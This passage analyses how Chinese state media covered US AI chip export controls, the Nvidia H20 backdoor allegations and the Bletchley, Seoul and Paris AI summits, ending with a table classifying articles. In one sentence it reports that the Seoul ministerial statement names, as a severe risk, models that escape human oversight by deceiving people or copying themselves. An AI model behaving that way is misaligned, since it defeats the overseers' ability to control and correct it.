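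Chinese state media also passed up chances to attack the AI safety case for the controls. The Diffusion Rule covered the weights of advanced models (the numbers a model learns in training) as well as chips. Its stated aims included making it less likely that malicious actors would obtain such models, according to Jones Day's *New Export Control Rule Regulates Global Diffusion of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). This was about as close as the chip controls came to an AI safety measure, but Xinhua and Global Times mentioned the "model parameters" only as one more restricted export. When a China Daily editorial quoted Raimondo as saying that China must not get chips to "train their frontier models", the newspaper responded by appealing for fair competition and did not dispute that frontier models might be dangerous.

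The simplest explanation for Chinese writers' silence on AI safety is that American officials defended the controls mainly on military grounds, so there was no safety argument to rebut. The silence is therefore neither an endorsement nor a dismissal of Western worries about AI.

### The security case against Nvidia's H20

In the summer of 2025 Chinese outlets used a security argument of their own against an American product. On 31 July, soon after Washington agreed to let Nvidia sell the H20 to China again, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, summoned the company to explain possible "backdoors", hidden ways of getting round a chip's security. The regulator's notice, translated in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks*, cites American lawmakers' calls for tracking functions in exported chips and says American AI experts had revealed that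 Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was already mature. Geopolitechs has "security risks" where Fortune (2025) has "safety risks", because anquan can mean either. The regulator was worried about sabotage and data theft, not about AI escaping human control.

The next day, People's Daily posted a commentary titled "Nvidia, how can I trust you?", with a video, to a commentary account on the messaging app WeChat. Reuters' *China state media says Nvidia must provide 'security proofs' to regain trust* and news organisations around the world attributed it to People's Daily, but it never appeared in the printed newspaper, as David Bandurski of the China Media Project, which studies Chinese journalism, pointed out. Its writer, Meng Fanzhe, signed off as "your Party newspaper commentary guy" rather than as a "People's Daily commentator", the formal byline for the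 leadership's agreed views. Bandurski compares the tactic to the way the party uses Global Times. The post is good evidence that someone wanted to pressure Nvidia, but much weaker evidence that the leadership had settled on a position.

Yuyuan Tantian claimed that Nvidia's chips could perform a "remote shutdown" through a hardware backdoor, according to The Express Tribune's *Nvidia H20 chips 'unsafe for China', says Chinese state media*. Global Times gave its Chinese readers a technical account in *警惕!芯片安装"后门",招数不少* ("Beware! There are many ways to put a 'backdoor' in a chip") (Ma and Wu, 2025). One of its experts was Zhou Hongyi of 360, who in 2023 had thought it too early to worry about the risks of large language models. Zhou said that someone could hide tracking code in the software that runs a graphics chip and add it during a routine update. A university researcher added that outsiders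 could not quickly check the H20 because most of its design is secret.

The worry about backdoors had some basis. Ma and Wu cite the Chip Security Act, a May 2025 bill that would have required location tracking in advanced AI chips within 180 days, and a congressman who wanted to stop unlicensed chips from starting up. They also recall the Clipper chip, which the US National Security Agency promoted in 1993 so that officials could listen to encrypted calls. These examples show only that a backdoor is conceivable. Nobody in these articles demonstrates one in the H20, and Nvidia denied that its chips have any.

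The coverage also pointed to commercial motives. China Daily's *US putting its old-generation chips on Chinese table* (2025), published on 4 August, defends the regulator's inquiry as protecting users' data, but mostly discusses the US wish to hold back Huawei. It quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who said that the US sold China only its fourth-best chip and wanted to keep the Chinese using American technology. Two weeks later, in the same newspaper's global edition, Huang and Guo's *Future tech competition* (2025) argued that Washington had moved from blocking technology to dominating markets. By this argument, the US contains China both when it withholds chips and when it sells them. Lutnick's remarks give the argument some support, but it leaves Washington with no chip policy that these writers would accept as innocent.

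McGuire thinks China's refusal to allow imports of the H20 was almost certainly a negotiating tactic. Chinese outlets make the same accusation of bad faith about the American controls, and the evidence for McGuire's claim is no better than theirs. The dispute does show that state media object when the US restricts chip sales to China, but have no general objection to restricting trade in chips on security grounds.

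Coverage of the 2026 rules repeats the earlier argument, though how strongly it is worded can depend on the translator. In June a Commerce Ministry spokesperson accused Washington of abusing export controls "under the pretext of national security" in Global Times' *China urges US to correct erroneous practices* (2026), but only "in the name of national security" in Xinhua's *China says US abuse of export controls disrupts global semiconductor industrial, supply chains* (2026). In November the US issued a rule on remote access to what it called "American super intelligence technology". Guo's reply in Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026) addressed overstretched national security and disrupted trade, but not whether superintelligence might be dangerous.

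## Both treatments at once: the Bletchley, Seoul and Paris summits

Chinese writers could attack Washington over the chip controls without discussing whether advanced AI is dangerous. That was harder when they covered the AI summits, because governments met there to discuss the danger and the hosts decided which talks China could join. In many articles, the writers both described AI risk as a shared concern and portrayed the hosts as gatekeepers.

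### Bletchley

Britain invited China to the November 2023 Bletchley summit over the objections of some British politicians. China, the United States, Britain and 25 other countries signed the declaration on AI risks, according to SiliconANGLE's *28 countries sign Bletchley Declaration on AI safety* (2023). But the British government reserved some sessions for its allies.

On 1 November, before the summit opened, Global Times published an editorial that mixes the two treatments. In the middle passages, which express shared concern, Global Times writes that AI's risks concern "the fate of all mankind" and that the world needs a common "steering wheel and brakes" for the technology. It supports the summit whatever Britain's motives for hosting it, and lists President Biden's executive order on AI and the European Union's AI Act alongside Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative as similar efforts.

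The gatekeeping passages come before and after. The editors write that a "global" summit without China would be ironic, and complain that Liz Truss, a former prime minister, had asked her successor Rishi Sunak to withdraw the invitation. They end with the Initiative's clause against exclusive groups. The gatekeeping is mild because they accuse British politicians of narrow-mindedness but don't call Britain's worries about AI false. Their complaint even depends on the danger being real, because it would hardly matter who attended a summit about AI if AI were not a problem for everyone.

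Global Times' news report of 2 November, *China, US, UK sign declaration to lay groundwork for AI global governance* (2023), has the same mixture but a harsher second half. It opens by explaining that the declaration "posits" a catastrophic risk to humanity, and it welcomes China's signature. Li Zonghui, a legal scholar in Nanjing, predicted that people would one day see the declaration as the origin of AI governance. Li also praised China for letting companies sell AI first and adding rules when needed. This is odd praise in an article about catastrophic risk, because rules that follow a catastrophe come too late, but the reporters don't remark on it.

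The gatekeeping half of the Global Times article begins under the subheading "Toxic competition". Britain's deputy prime minister, Oliver Dowden, had told Bloomberg that it might not be appropriate for China to join some sessions among "like-minded countries". Earlier reports said Britain was considering excluding China from half the sessions for fear of spying. Global Times called that fear an unfounded excuse. Qin An, of the China Society of Police Law, accused the like-minded countries of following an American strategy to form a "small circle" against China. Unnamed analysts called it hypocritical to court China in some areas while cracking down on it in others.

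Dowden's remark supports the complaint about closed sessions. The charge of hypocrisy is weaker, because a government can want China to sign a statement about a shared danger and still worry about Chinese spies. These writers allege that espionage is the pretext, so, like those who covered the chip controls, they are not calling AI safety itself a pretext.

Xinhua reported none of this friction and mentioned neither Truss nor the closed sessions. Its *China calls for AI safety cooperation at summit* relays the Chinese delegation's view that AI governance affects "the fate of all of humanity" and that countries should strengthen their control of the technology's risks. The delegation also asked for more representation for developing countries. CGTN's *Chinese vice science minister leads delegation to AI Summit in UK* (2023) credits Xinhua and repeats most of its text, so it adds little independent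 evidence.

Two days later CGTN ran a commentary with nearly the opposite emphasis. *China's presence glorifies the AI Safety Summit 2023* (Bosu, 2023), by an Indian contributor to Chinese media, praises Chinese technology at length and blames Truss's letter on an "anti-Chinese culture" in the West. It mentions the risks of AI only in the last paragraph.

Other state-run papers also emphasized China's presence, but by citing Western sources. China Daily's *China's AI initiative serves common good* (2023) opens with Elon Musk telling Sunak that the summit would be "pointless" without the Chinese. In Science and Technology Daily, Long (2023) cited a European news site that called the summit a diplomatic success because it brought senior Chinese and American officials together.

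Global Times's Chinese-language report was calmer than its English coverage and did not mention Truss, Dowden or the spying allegations. Cui and Chen (2023), in *首届AI峰会落幕,《布莱奇利宣言》能否防止“智能叛变”?*, ask whether the declaration can prevent an AI "mutiny". A legal scholar tells them that developers should align models with human values and prevent misuse, such as the writing of malicious code. Zeng Yi, who attended the summit, hopes that 40 or more countries will come to the next one and thinks the United Nations is the best place for global governance, but concedes that this was not a Western-only meeting. Another scholar wants rules on Western control of AI platforms.

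The coverage does make the danger sound smaller, though. Cui and Chen describe one of the two main concerns in the declaration as "unconscious control", and the legal scholar illustrates it with chatbots that state convincing falsehoods, a much smaller problem than AI rebelling against humans.

### Seoul

South Korea and Britain kept the Bletchley guest list for the Seoul summit of May 2024 and invited China only to the ministers' meeting, as CSIS's *The AI Seoul Summit* explains. China was therefore absent on the first day, when leaders of ten countries and the EU adopted the Seoul Declaration. The same governments signed a statement of intent (AI Seoul Summit, 2024) that became the basis for an international network of AI safety institutes, the government-backed bodies that test advanced models.

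China did attend on the second day. *Results of Parliamentary Vice-Minister for Internal Affairs and Communications, Nishida Shoji’s participation* (Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, 2024) lists it among the participants, but not among the 27 countries that adopted the ministerial statement along with the EU. *Nations agree to develop shared risk thresholds for AI* (Landi, 2024) also reports that China took part in the talks without signing.

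China did not sign the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). The statement names as severe risks models that could help people make chemical or biological weapons, and models that could escape human oversight by deceiving people or copying themselves. None of these sources explains why China did not sign. Its officials may have disliked the prominent role the statement gave to safety institutes, which China did not yet have, so the missing signature is poor evidence that they doubted the risks.

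Searches of the four core outlets for coverage of the Seoul summit turned up only a signed commentary by a Global Times reporter. As the summit began, US Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo published a plan for the American AI Safety Institute and said the rules for AI should come from "societies that uphold human rights, safety and trust". The reporter replied that everyone in the global supply chain should write the rules, not countries picked by Washington, and connected the plan to a US wish to prolong its technological hegemony. Because the commentary targets a safety body, it comes closer than any of the chip coverage to calling AI safety itself a pretext.

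The reporter's objection is about who gets to write the rules. Raimondo's wording gave some grounds for it, since it implied a group that excluded China. The reporter does not claim that the institute's tests are a sham, and acknowledges in one sentence that AI may pose "unpredictable risks".

China Daily reported the Seoul summit neutrally. *Seoul session stresses AI safety in declaration* (Yang, 2024) named the governments behind the declaration and described the new network without complaint. A day later, *AI safety, innovation highlighted at Seoul meeting* (Yang, 2024) reported that the Chinese company Zhipu AI had joined 15 others in promising to develop AI safely. It also noted that fewer countries took part than at Bletchley and that the chief executives of OpenAI and Tesla stayed away, but did not mention that the Chinese government had declined to sign the declaration.

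The complaint about the network came in November 2024, when the United States was about to host its members in San Francisco, as GZERO Media reported. In *Can't leave China out of AI*, published in China Daily, the Chinese professors Li and Li (2024) write that China was deliberately keeping its distance from Western efforts to set global norms, but they also insist that others "must not" exclude it. These two accounts of China's absence are compatible if China wants to help write the rules at the United Nations instead of joining a Western group, but then it has partly excluded itself. Li and Li give no evidence that China asked to join the network and was refused. They also treat the institutes' safety work as genuine.

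### Paris

China had a much more prominent role at the Paris summit in February 2025. Xi's special representative, Vice-Premier Zhang Guoqing, outranked the vice-minister who had gone to Bletchley. China was among the 61 countries and regional blocs that signed the final statement, according to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*, while the United States and Britain refused. By then China also had its own safety body, the new China AI Safety and Development Association. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) counts Chinese participation at Bletchley among the steps that led to it.

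Yet Global Times' *Hope Paris summit opens a new chapter in global AI cooperation* (2025), the editorial of 10 February, is more suspicious than the one before Bletchley. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, had recently impressed the industry with a cheap model that anyone could download, and several governments had suspended access to it. The editors put the governments' "security" reasons in quotation marks and call them a pretext. They name ethical problems, threats to privacy and deepfakes (realistic fake images or recordings) as dangers, but don't mention catastrophic risk. They also call pressure to "pick sides" one of the biggest clouds over technological progress. Instead of the brakes they wanted before Bletchley, they now ask for "traffic lights" and a shared racetrack.

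The editors argue that the doubts about DeepSeek are empty because Nvidia, Amazon and Microsoft quickly offered its model to their own customers. That shows the model is useful, but it doesn't address a government's concern about where DeepSeek's own app sends people's data.

The Chinese version, Global Times' *希望巴黎峰会开启全球AI合作新章* (2025), puts the word *anquan* in quotation marks but says only that governments acted "on the grounds of" it, so the translator added "pretext". Elsewhere the English is milder, translating 围剿 ("encircle and suppress") as "counter" in describing what American lawmakers want to do to China's AI.

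Global Times' news pages were more varied. In *China eyes global cooperation at AI summit in Paris* (2025), the legal scholar Zhang Linghan argues that freely available models make international work on safety more urgent because anyone can misuse them. *AI Action Summit kicks off in Paris with aim of harnessing potential* (2025) quotes a Tsinghua University researcher who welcomes the move beyond a narrow focus on safety, and the Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun, who objects to "overstretching" national security. It also quotes French President Macron, who said it was wrong to ban a technology because of its country of origin.

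A week later the Chinese edition printed warnings that the editorial had left out. Shang's *近观欧洲筹划如何“重返AI赛场”* mostly describes Europe's attempt to catch up, but also reports from a side event hosted by the new Chinese association. Max Tegmark, whose institute had published the pause letter, told the audience there that humanity needs powerful AI tools, not systems that replace people. Participants told Shang that agreement on this point might encourage cooperation between China and the United States.

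Xinhua again left out the quarrel over DeepSeek bans. Xinhua's *China willing to promote AI development with other countries* (2025) and CGTN's *China calls for common development, security in field of AI* (2025) summarise Zhang Guoqing's speech on cooperation and mention no specific danger. A fuller roundup, Xinhua's *AI summit calls for intl' efforts to establish open, inclusive governance framework* (2025), quotes a French researcher on the risks of powerful models. It reports that the United States refused to sign but omits that Britain also refused.

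The refusals let Chinese outlets present the West as the side that would not commit to safe AI. CGTN's *Why won't U.S., UK sign AI pact despite criticism* quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who called for more urgency and described the summit as a "missed opportunity", a criticism that applies as much to the governments that signed. The article also gives Britain's explanation that the statement did too little about national security and global governance. It ends with a British fact-checking organisation's warning that the refusal could damage Britain's credibility on safe AI. CGTN also quotes Guo's objection to politicising technology "under the pretext of national security".

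In Science and Technology Daily, Gong's *AI an Inclusive Tool for Global Development* (2025) likewise contrasts China's signature with the two refusals. China Daily published two editorials. *Cooperation vital to keep the genie in the bottle* (2025) takes the risks seriously and accuses nobody, though it dismisses the results of the first two summits as symbolic. *AI needs global consensus on its governance* (2025), published after the refusals, warns that badly handled AI could "wreak immeasurable havoc" and attacks the American "chips blockade".

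### Three explanations

| Date | Outlet | Kind of article | China's status | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Nov 2023 | Global Times | Editorial | Bletchley: some sessions only; signed | Both |
| 1 Nov 2023 | Xinhua | Report of officials' speech | As above | Shared concern |
| 1 Nov 2023 | CGTN | News, based on Xinhua | As above | Shared concern |
| 2 Nov 2023 | Global Times | News with quoted experts | As above | Both |
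| 3 Nov 2023 | CGTN (Bosu) | Outside commentary | As above | Mostly gatekeeping |
| 11 Nov 2023 | Global Times, Chinese (Cui and Chen) | News with quoted experts | As above | Mostly shared concern |
| About 22 May 2024 | Global Times | Signed commentary | Seoul: ministers' meeting only; did not sign | Mostly gatekeeping |
| 22 May 2024 | China Daily (Yang) | News | As above | Neutral |
| 23 May 2024 | China Daily (Yang) | News | As above | Neutral |
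| 5 Nov 2024 | China Daily (Li and Li) | Outside commentary | Not in the institute network | Mild gatekeeping |
| 10 Feb 2025 | Global Times | Editorial | Paris: sent a vice-premier; signed | Mostly gatekeeping |
| 10 Feb 2025 | Global Times | News with quoted experts | As above | Mild gatekeeping |
| 11 Feb 2025 | China Daily | Editorial | As above | Shared concern |
| 11 Feb 2025 | Xinhua | Report of officials' speech | As above | Neutral |
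| 12 Feb 2025 | Xinhua | News roundup | As above | Mild shared concern |
| 13 Feb 2025 | CGTN | News | As above | Both, mildly |
| 13 Feb 2025 | China Daily | Editorial | As above | Both |
| 17 Feb 2025 | Global Times, Chinese (Shang) | Long news feature | As above | Shared concern in part |

Being left out by the hosts could explain only some of the Chinese outlets' complaints. It fits the reaction to Dowden's closed sessions and the professors' article about the institute network. It does not fit Paris, where China sent its most senior representative and signed the statement, yet Global Times made its plainest accusation of a pretext. Nor does it fit the neutral China Daily reports from Seoul, where China had a smaller role. Counting the DeepSeek bans as exclusion could save the explanation, but the chip controls were in force during all three summits. Under a definition that loose, China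 was always excluded from something, and the explanation could never be shown to be wrong.

The summits' agendas better explain how much the coverage discusses danger. Bletchley was about the risks of advanced AI, the organisers in Seoul added innovation and inclusivity, and France chose five themes, with no separate one for safety. The Global Times editorials changed similarly, moving from the fate of mankind to deepfakes. But ministers in Seoul described severe risks in detail, yet the Global Times reporter gave risk one sentence, and China Daily's strongest warning came after Paris. The agendas also cannot explain why Global Times complained about exclusive groups at a summit devoted to safety. DeepSeek may explain the newspaper's change of tone just as well, since by 2025 China had a successful product to defend against foreign suspicion.

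The type of article best predicts whether it contains a complaint. Xinhua's reports on Chinese officials' speeches contain no accusations, even those from Bletchley, where the delegation had reason to feel slighted. Most of the accusations come from editorials, commentators and quoted experts. Officials do complain, but Guo did so at press briefings in Beijing, whereas Zhang was a guest in Paris. The exceptions are China Daily's editorial of 11 February, which accuses nobody, and Cui and Chen's report, which quotes several experts but contains almost no complaints.

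Article type is also hard to separate from outlet here, because all the Xinhua articles are news and Global Times supplied much of the opinion. A Xinhua commentary or a People's Daily editorial on one of the summits would help separate the two, but searches found neither.
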